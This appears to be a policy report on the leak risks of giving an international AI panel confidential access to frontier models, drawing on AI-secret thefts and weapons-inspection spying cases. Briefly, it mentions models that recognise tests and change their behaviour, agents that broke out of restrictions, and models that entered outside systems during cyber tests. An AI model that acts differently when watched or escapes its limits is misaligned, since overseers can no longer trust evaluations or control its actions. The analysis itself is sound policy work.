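Assessors need less access to obtain hazardous findings than to obtain anything else that could leak. An assessor with only black-box access may discover a sequence of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards, which is why queries are rated high for jailbreaking. An assessor who reads the developer's test reports gets such findings without having to search for them. A useful prompt may be only a paragraph long and a test score is a single number, so limiting the amount of data that assessors can take out would not prevent these leaks. The developer might learn that a prompt had leaked when somebody used it, but a rival government that learned a test score would not need to reveal that it knew.

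Experts can also give away a finding without stating it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers what Americans and Chinese could discuss in unofficial dialogues about AI risks without leaking sensitive information. It distinguishes the spread of technical knowledge from "unintended capabilities disclosure", or revealing how capable a country's or developer's systems already are. Participants who hear that a developer has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability may infer that its models could have it. They may draw the same conclusion if the developer suddenly tightens its precautions, or if someone who knows its unreleased models keeps bringing up cyberattacks.

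A panel with confidential access could also leak information through its published work. If its members saw an unreleased model and then added a chapter on biological weapons, a rival could guess that the model had prompted the addition, even if the chapter cited only public research.

Guest and Williams conclude that rivals can still discuss a good deal:

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
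| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from outside audits and risk assessments | Details of an audit that reveal a model's architecture or training data |
| Regulation | Comparing how countries regulate AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How a developer secures its weights |
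| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping systems from seeking power; making systems interact safely | Methods that also make models more useful, such as better training on human feedback |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether a model could evade human control | Whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |

The last row matters most for panels. A rival could use testers' elicitation techniques to bring out the same ability in its own models, and it has an obvious use for a model that is good at cyberattacks. It is harder to see how a rival could use a model's escape from human control against another country. By this standard, the subject of the UN panel's September brief, AI agents that broke out of their restrictions at OpenAI, is among the safer ones for experts from rival states to examine together. The distinction is not sharp, because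 an agent may need hacking skills to break out, and Guest and Williams acknowledge that methods for testing evasion could help someone build more capable agents of any kind.

Their advice covers only what is on the agenda. They do not consider whether attending a meeting makes participants easier targets for spies, or weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits. They do note that many of these discussions would be more productive if participants could cite unpublished information, which is also the argument for giving a panel deeper access.

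### How well developers protect these secrets now

A panel adds less harm if a rival can already steal the same secret from the developer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) provides the usual scale for judging this. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
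| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider needs far less |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers publish too little for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures for each, because the company expects those measures to change. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has reached SL2 and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above it. The post also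 criticises Anthropic's security standard for excluding insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access.

Developers still seem to be short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its work. They write in their draft that some SL5 measures take years to prepare and that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.

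If developers are still below SL4, China's intelligence services may already be able to steal a frontier model's weights, so a panel would add little to that risk. The estimates are less informative about algorithmic secrets and test results, which are kept in more places than weights and may not have the same protection.

Copying secrets to a panel can also lower their protection. If a developer at SL3 sends a test report to a secretariat at SL1, an amateur may be able to steal it. Having members read the report on the developer's premises avoids this problem, but they could still disclose what they remember. In some ways a panel member from a rival state is less dangerous than an employee whom that state has planted. The host knows who the member is, can escort them and can choose what they see, whereas a planted employee may have months to look around.

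### What assessors lose with shallow access

Restricting assessors' access protects secrets but makes their conclusions less reliable. Outside evaluators already work with limited access, information and time. Hurel and colleagues summarise a 2024 argument by Stephen Casper and others against relying on black-box tests alone. Assessors can try only a limited number of requests, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. Without knowing how a model works, they may also misjudge why it gave a particular answer.

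The limit on the number of requests matters most for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 requests, an assessor who sends it 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, yet a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily. With access to the model's internals, the assessor could search for the kinds of request that trigger the failure instead of waiting for one to turn up.

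If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a black-box test shows that its safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. To find out, testers need a version without the safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to give independent evaluators such versions where appropriate, along with access to internal components. But testing without safeguards also makes a leak more damaging, because the test records may include a working attack.

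Participants at a RUSI meeting in May 2026 concluded that black-box testing, which uses only a developer's ordinary interface, is no longer adequate for advanced frontier models, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. One reason was that some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. Assessors may therefore need access to a model's internal representations and its raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. A developer has reason to hesitate over sharing the chain of thought too, because a rival could use it for distillation.

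Nobody has settled how much access is enough. Hurel and colleagues cite Miles Brundage and others, who found in January 2026 that "minimum access" for outside evaluators had no agreed meaning. The European code requires "sufficient access" but does not define what that means in practice. Developers are therefore free to offer little access, and evaluators have no standard for showing that it was too little.

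Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask only for the access that a particular evaluation requires. A panel would often need much less than the weights. To judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, panel members could read the raw chain of thought from a sample of test runs, without needing the training recipe. To judge a developer's claim about cyberattacks, they would need the full test results and some assurance that the developer had not left out the worst ones. A reader with no access to the model can check the reasoning in a report on such tests, but someone has to repeat a few of the tests to check the results.

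## Documented thefts and leaks of AI secrets

Since 2022, people have obtained AI secrets by working for a developer, being given access by one, querying its public service, or breaking into its systems. There are few public cases, and several came to light only because someone involved talked about what they had or posted it online.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. The trade secrets concerned how to train and run models at scale and did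 not include any model's weights.

Ding pasted text and diagrams into the notes app on his work laptop, which Google's monitoring did not catch, and then exported the notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he also asked a former intern to swipe his badge at headquarters while he was in China. He had become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began, because Ding had told potential investors at a Chinese technology conference that he could replicate Google's supercomputing platform.

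At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said Google had described much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". They compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

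A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that this was not enough and threw out all seven espionage convictions, but the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes remarks in which Chhabria saw no indication that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that he came to want to "make money off" them.

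On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced former Google engineer Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five, but still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

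A panel member would have far less opportunity than Ding, who had a year to copy files unsupervised. But Ding lived where an American court could imprison him, and a member who had gone home to Beijing or Moscow would be much harder to punish.

Other insider disputes have involved no foreign government. In a civil suit filed in August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, alleged that a former engineer had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The case suggests that competitors, like states, want these secrets.

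### People with permission to use a model

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders copy files from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files, and nobody has publicly established who leaked them. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risk. In July Meta made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

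The French developer Mistral lost weights in a similar way. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model that performed surprisingly well appeared online. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Mistral had watermarked the file, which could help trace a leak but did not prevent this one.

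Meta and Mistral had both given outsiders the model weights, which a developer does not need to do for a panel. Neither company was guarding its most valuable secret. Meta meant LLaMA to circulate among researchers, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model quite openly. The cases are good evidence that a file will leak once enough people have a copy, but weaker evidence about the risk from people who can only use a model on the developer's machines.

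The 2026 breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview comes closer to that situation. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking, and the intruders were able to use it but did not obtain its weights. A handful of people in a private Discord group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they then guessed where the model was from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI. The breach therefore depended on weaknesses at two outside companies.

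The public learned of it because someone familiar with the group told Bloomberg and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The same person said the group was still using the model, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought the leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, so thousands of people could probably use the model. If 2,000 people had access and each independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random online group did. That is a guess, because the group had a member inside the contractor and a foreign intelligence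 service may not have had one.

### Distillation through a public service

Distillation requires only the access a customer has. The technique is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that collect outputs on a very large scale and disguise who they are.

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface for software developers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. After DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish it. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made broader accusations that also covered the Chinese developers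 Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published that September, sets out the fullest case and names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the US agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and they used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Some requests were meant to extract a model's chain of thought, which can teach a student model more than a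 final answer does.

Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but three of the 12, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Most of the others came out after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. These errors do not undermine the finding that large-scale distillation took place, which several American developers had reported from their own records, but they make the advisory a poor guide to how much American models contributed to R1.

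China rejects the charge. Its embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese regulators were less combative in private when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

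The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. The US agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy, and the official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because it affects how much credit Chinese developers get for their progress. An outsider could settle the question only by comparing models trained with and without the distilled data, and no company has published such a comparison for its leading model.

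The harm from a panel leak would depend partly on how much Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models. If they rely mainly on those outputs, they may lack the methods to reach the frontier alone, and a leaked training recipe would be valuable to them. It would become more valuable if American companies got better at blocking distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects better blocking to weaken the models that depend on distillation, according to Axios. If Chinese developers already have strong methods of their own, the recipe would help them less.

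For black-box access, a panel's volume of requests would be tiny by comparison. Forty members who each sent 1,000 requests and received 1,000 tokens in reply to each would collect 40 million tokens, or 4% of a billion. But a small set of answers can be useful. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. A panel's records from testing an unreleased model could easily be that large, so a host would have reason to control the records as well as the number of requests.

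### Break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. It also did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

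In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). This was closer to a test than a theft, because Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

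According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on the Washington Post's coverage, Cathedral reached meeting records, salary details and staff messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach the code of the AI systems or any weights. Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through flaws in commercial products Anthropic had bought from other companies. Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access that day.

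Cathedral presented the results as a warning that ordinary business software can expose the most advanced companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. According to 凤凰网, Stamos judged the problem serious and common to many companies, and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

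In both break-ins, the intruders reached conversations but not model weights. Developers can concentrate their defences on the few places that hold weights, but their researchers routinely discuss methods in ordinary messaging software.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the best-documented cases. It leaves out the xAI lawsuit, in which the theft is only alleged.

| Case | Who obtained it | What they obtained | How it came to light | Evidence that a state directed it |
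|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Designs for chips and training systems | Employee's public presentation | Judge found too little evidence of intent to benefit the Chinese government |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hacker | Staff discussions of technology | Press report, over a year later | None; OpenAI believed the hacker acted privately |
| Meta, 2023 | Unknown person, after release to researchers | Weights | Public posting | None |
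| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Public posting | None |
| Six Chinese developers, 2024–26 | Users of public services | Outputs | Developers' monitoring and US agencies | Agencies allege likely government awareness, not direction |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractor's worker and others | Use of a restricted model | Source who spoke to Bloomberg | None |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Security company | Business records and staff messages | Company's own report; partly Anthropic's monitoring | None |

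People with some authorized access, or their associates, were responsible for the Google and Mistral cases, the April case at Anthropic and probably the LLaMA leak. In both cases where weights leaked, the developer had decided to share them outside the company. No thief is publicly known to have copied the weights of a leading closed model from the developer's own systems.

The cases also don't show a state ordering a theft. State involvement is clearest in distillation, where researchers at Chinese military institutions trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) traces this through more than 80 academic papers and patents. These researchers work for the state, but they used model outputs, and a published paper is not evidence of a covert operation. Reuters also found that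 Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to copy American models.

These cases are better evidence of how secrets get out than of who is behind it. They don't show that states aren't trying, because a court needs proof of what a thief intended, and a competent intelligence service tries not to leave any. In Ding's case, a jury found the evidence sufficient, but a judge disagreed.

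### Why a clean record says little about panels

No international panel, national institute or independent evaluator such as METR is known to have passed on a developer's secrets. The closest case is the April breach at Anthropic. The group that got in included a worker at an evaluation contractor, but the contractor worked for Anthropic, and nobody has shown that a government received anything.

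This clean record is almost useless as evidence about panels, because neither the UN panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* has been given a developer's secrets to protect. It is better evidence about national institutes, which have tested unreleased models since 2024. But each institute works for one government, which can vet its staff and prosecute them, so its record cannot show how experts from rival states would behave.

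Ten years of deep access with no known leaks would be weak evidence that a panel is careful unless the host had a good way of detecting leaks. Suppose a careless panel has a 30% chance of leaking in any year, a careful one has a 1% chance, and investigators discover one leak in ten. Over ten years, the careless panel would have no known leaks about 74% of the time, and the careful one about 99% of the time. A host that initially thought a panel was equally likely to be careless or careful would therefore be only about 57% confident that it was careful after ten years with no known leaks. If investigators discovered nine leaks in ten, that confidence would rise to about 96%.

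Detection appears to be poor. Ding's copying went unnoticed for more than a year, until he gave himself away. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its own models had entered outside systems during tests. It found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, including those of an incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These were accidents, and Anthropic had the complete records and good reason to search them, whereas a panel member who repeats a test result at home leaves no record to search.

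### Whether a panel adds much to existing exposure

Supporters of deeper access can argue that developers already leak so much that a panel would make little difference. The Mythos programme lends this argument some support. In the earlier example, 2,000 people, each with a 0.1% annual chance of leaking, produced an 86% chance of at least one leak in a year. Adding 40 panel members with the same risk raises that chance only to 87%. A developer that trusts thousands of employees at dozens of companies cannot easily object to 40 more people based on numbers alone.

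It can object to who they are. If two of the 40 were under pressure from their governments and each had an 18% chance of leaking, the total chance of a leak would rise to about 91%. It also matters who receives the secrets. Most of the 2,000 people would be more likely to leak to friends or competitors, while any leak from those two would go to a rival state.

The argument from exposure is also much stronger for some secrets than for others. It works best for the outputs of public models, which Chinese developers already collect in quantities no panel could match. It has fairly good support for algorithmic secrets, since an employee and a hacker both obtained technical information from leading developers. For the weights of closed models, it rests on estimates of what capable states could steal, because the public record contains no confirmed theft from a developer's own systems. It has the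 least support for findings about hazardous capabilities, because none of the cases in the table is known to have involved confidential test results, although staff messages could contain some. Existing leaks are therefore a poor argument for sharing these findings, which are what a panel most needs to see.

Opponents reply that security is improving, and that a panel could become the weakest point. Developers have more reason to improve than before. After the incidents in its cyber tests, Anthropic admitted "a failure of operational security" and announced changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The announcement doesn't prove that the changes work, and Cathedral got in two months later. But Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the company's inner defences are stronger than those around its suppliers. The earlier formula for a panel's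 added risk implies that the same panel adds more risk when the other routes to a secret are harder to use.

Cathedral also avoided the developer's own defences by going through a supplier, as a spy would be expected to do. The Discord group used a contractor's access and information stolen from Mercor. Professional evaluators have also been a weak point. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner and run in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. No secrets are known to have leaked, but the partner made a basic error despite specialising in testing AI. A UN secretariat with little experience of protecting such material would be unlikely to do better at first.

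This evidence is strongest against giving a panel copies of secret material or standing accounts on a developer's systems. Contractors and suppliers were useful to intruders because they held credentials, data or remote access. Panel members who only read a test report in a developer's office hold nothing comparable for a hacker to steal. The known AI cases provide almost no evidence about how often experts from a rival state would pass on what they remember.

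## When international inspectors were used or accused as spies

AI panels have not yet been tested on keeping secrets, but international weapons inspectors have handled secrets for decades. An inspectorate can fail to protect secrets in three ways: a member state uses it as cover for spying, someone who works for it leaks, or an outsider breaks in. Each calls for different safeguards, so it matters which have happened.

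### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but UNSCOM depended on governments for almost all its resources. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, UNSCOM started without a formal budget, and governments lent it nearly all its staff and paid their salaries. Governments also supplied equipment and satellite photographs, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

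Some of the people they lent came from intelligence services. Time magazine reported in January 1999 that France, Britain and Russia had all sent intelligence and weapons experts, including a senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

UNSCOM began eavesdropping because Iraq was hiding weapons from it. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how the concealment worked. The organisations that moved the weapons also guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to them for clues about weapons would also learn how Iraq protected him. This is a clear case of what Coe and Vaynman call colocated secrets.

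UNSCOM's inspectors began eavesdropping in Iraq in February 1996, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, obtained radio scanners from Israeli intelligence, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts found 99% of the recordings useless. In March 1998, Time reported, American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and installed automatic devices that sent intercepted signals to the US National Security Agency. Inspectors had made the earlier recordings themselves, but now a member state received everything first and decided what to pass on.

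### What came out in 1999

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam's security services. The information had reportedly helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration then confirmed that it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It also confirmed that it had given the parts about banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and had kept other material. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime.

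On 2 March, the Post described a separate operation. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that, according to the Post's sources, the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM had not known about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate.

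The evidence for the second operation is weaker, because it rests on unnamed officials and documents, and the White House and State Department would not comment directly. But the allegation is more serious. UNSCOM had asked for the radio interception, though it is unclear how much it knew about what the Americans kept. If the Post was right about the cameras, a member state deceived the commission and used the commission's own equipment to eavesdrop.

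The people involved gave different accounts:

- **The US government** denied misusing the commission. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said that everything it did had supported UNSCOM's search for weapons, and that none of the intelligence gathered for that search had served to undermine the Iraqi regime. An unnamed intelligence official told Time that the devices had produced useful information but had helped "only moderately".
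- **Scott Ritter**, who had resigned in 1998 and accused Washington of undermining the inspectors, went furthest. He wrote that the CIA had placed covert operatives on inspection teams, and that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. The New York Times noted that he did not prove all his claims.
- **Rolf Ekéus**, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, denied in 1999 that he had known of the operation the Post described in March. In a 2002 interview he said that the Americans had managed to place two people in UNSCOM as experts and had wanted to know where Saddam was. He also said that he had resisted American pressure, and he doubted that the Americans had achieved their aim.

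Ekéus's interview appears in a text that Iraq sent to the UN, which Aldouri (2002) reproduces in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*. Iraq's foreign minister cited the interview as further proof of American spying but left out Ekéus's doubt that the spying had worked.

According to the NZ Herald, former inspector Sellström told the press that intercepts had clearly reached the American and Israeli military, and that some sites were bombed about a week after inspectors visited them. The timing suggests that information from the inspections may have been used to choose targets, but the United States was also watching Iraq by many other means.

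The inspections ended for reasons other than the scandal. Iraq had already banned them in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the air strikes that December. But the reports badly damaged the commission's standing while the Security Council was deciding whether to revive it. Russia called for its abolition, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

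Inspectors did not return until November 2002, nearly four years after they had left, and UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had worked on banned missiles in the meantime. The spying explains only part of that delay, because Iraq had other reasons to keep inspectors out, including its demand for an end to sanctions. But the United States had helped to discredit inspectors whose work it wanted to continue.

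### What UNMOVIC changed

That April, the United Nations (2000) published an organisational plan meant to make the new commission independent of the governments that had supplied its predecessor.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | Mostly UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments |
| Intelligence | No single channel for receiving it | One office receives it, and none goes back to governments |
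| Satellite photographs | Almost entirely from governments | Commercial images, with some from governments |
| Inspection equipment | Largely borrowed | Largely its own |

*UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) explains that the ban on sending intelligence back was a response to the 1999 allegations. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told Scoblic and Rice in *Anticipating Inspections* that under the rules only he and one specialist would see all the incoming intelligence, and the government that supplied it would decide whether anyone else could. He said that if he found inspectors who were also working for another agency, he would "throw them out". Governments had no say in whom he hired. A British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not even have to tell the government which Britons it employed (Hansard, 2002).

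UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, when the approach of war ended its work. No government is publicly known to have used UNMOVIC's staff or equipment for spying, as the United States used UNSCOM's. This record is encouraging, but it covers only 16 weeks.

The reforms did not protect UNMOVIC from surveillance by other means. DW's *U.N. Spy Allegations Widen* (2004) cites an Australian journalist's report, based on an intelligence source, that Blix's mobile phone was monitored whenever he was in Iraq. The transcripts reportedly went to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004), Blix suspected that the Americans had also bugged his office and home, but he had no hard evidence.

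UNMOVIC had accepted some of this risk. A member state provided the encryption for the inspectors' messages, and the commission recognised that some countries could probably break it. It cared mainly about stopping Iraq from reading them and thought it less essential to protect them from the states with the best codebreakers. An AI panel would have to treat that protection as essential, because those states include the ones competing to build the most capable models.

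Independence also had drawbacks. Governments had sent UNSCOM some of their best experts, at least in its early years, but UNMOVIC had to recruit its own in fields where few people had practical experience. Its refusal to share intelligence may have discouraged governments from supplying any, and private companies also held back information that might have been useful. UNMOVIC's account calls it naive to expect total cooperation from the private sector, which is a discouraging precedent for a panel that depends on AI companies.

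The UN's AI panel could not easily copy UNMOVIC's staffing reform because its members cannot be UN employees. They serve in a personal capacity, as the commissioners who advised UNSCOM did, but according to UNMOVIC's account, most of those commissioners inevitably echoed their countries' political views. Echoing a government's views is very different from passing it secrets, but it suggests that serving in a personal capacity does little to separate an expert from a government. The panel's secretariat could follow UNMOVIC more closely by employing its own staff and letting only them hold confidential material.

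### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectors

Iranian officials have long accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, of helping their enemies. The accusations intensified after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). A senior member of parliament said that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes, according to Iran International. The hardline newspaper Kayhan called Grossi an Israeli spy who should be executed, though Iran's ambassador to the UN condemned such calls.

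The most serious accusation is that IAEA documents led to the killing of scientists. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an online encyclopedia article, repeats this accusation and lists several of the dead. No public evidence shows that Grossi or an inspector gave Israel their names, and Israel had other ways to learn some of them. In 2007, for example, the Security Council named two of the scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in the published sanctions list of Resolution 1747.

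Iran's intelligence minister later announced that his service had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli files. According to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*, the files included personal details of Grossi and his family. The minister said Israel had spied on the IAEA. If the files are genuine, they are better evidence that Israel was watching the IAEA than that the IAEA was helping Israel. Israel could have obtained information about Iran either way, but the IAEA would have betrayed Iran only if it was helping Israel.

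When The Jerusalem Post covered the dispute in mid-2025, Grossi had not directly answered Kayhan's accusation and said his priority was to get inspectors back into the sites. The agency itself complained that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. UN officials had suspected something similar in the 1990s, when Iraq seemed to know in advance where UNSCOM's inspectors were going. An inspected state has reason to spy on inspectors, because it can hide things if it knows what they are looking for.

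The lack of evidence does not clear the agency completely, because it cannot prove that none of its staff ever passed on a name.

After the strikes, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency and barred Grossi from the country. Inspectors had begun to return to some sites by October 2025, but a second war broke out in February 2026. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that, according to Grossi, required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). By 19 November it had still not let the agency into the sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

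The spying accusations probably explain only part of this. Iran's envoy to the agency blames the military attacks and argues that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited security concerns and an American offer of a reward for nuclear information. Such an offer gives a host country reason to worry about anyone who has seen its sites, even if the inspectorate is honest. Iran might well have closed the bombed sites without any suspicion of spying, but the accusation gave it a justification the agency could not disprove.

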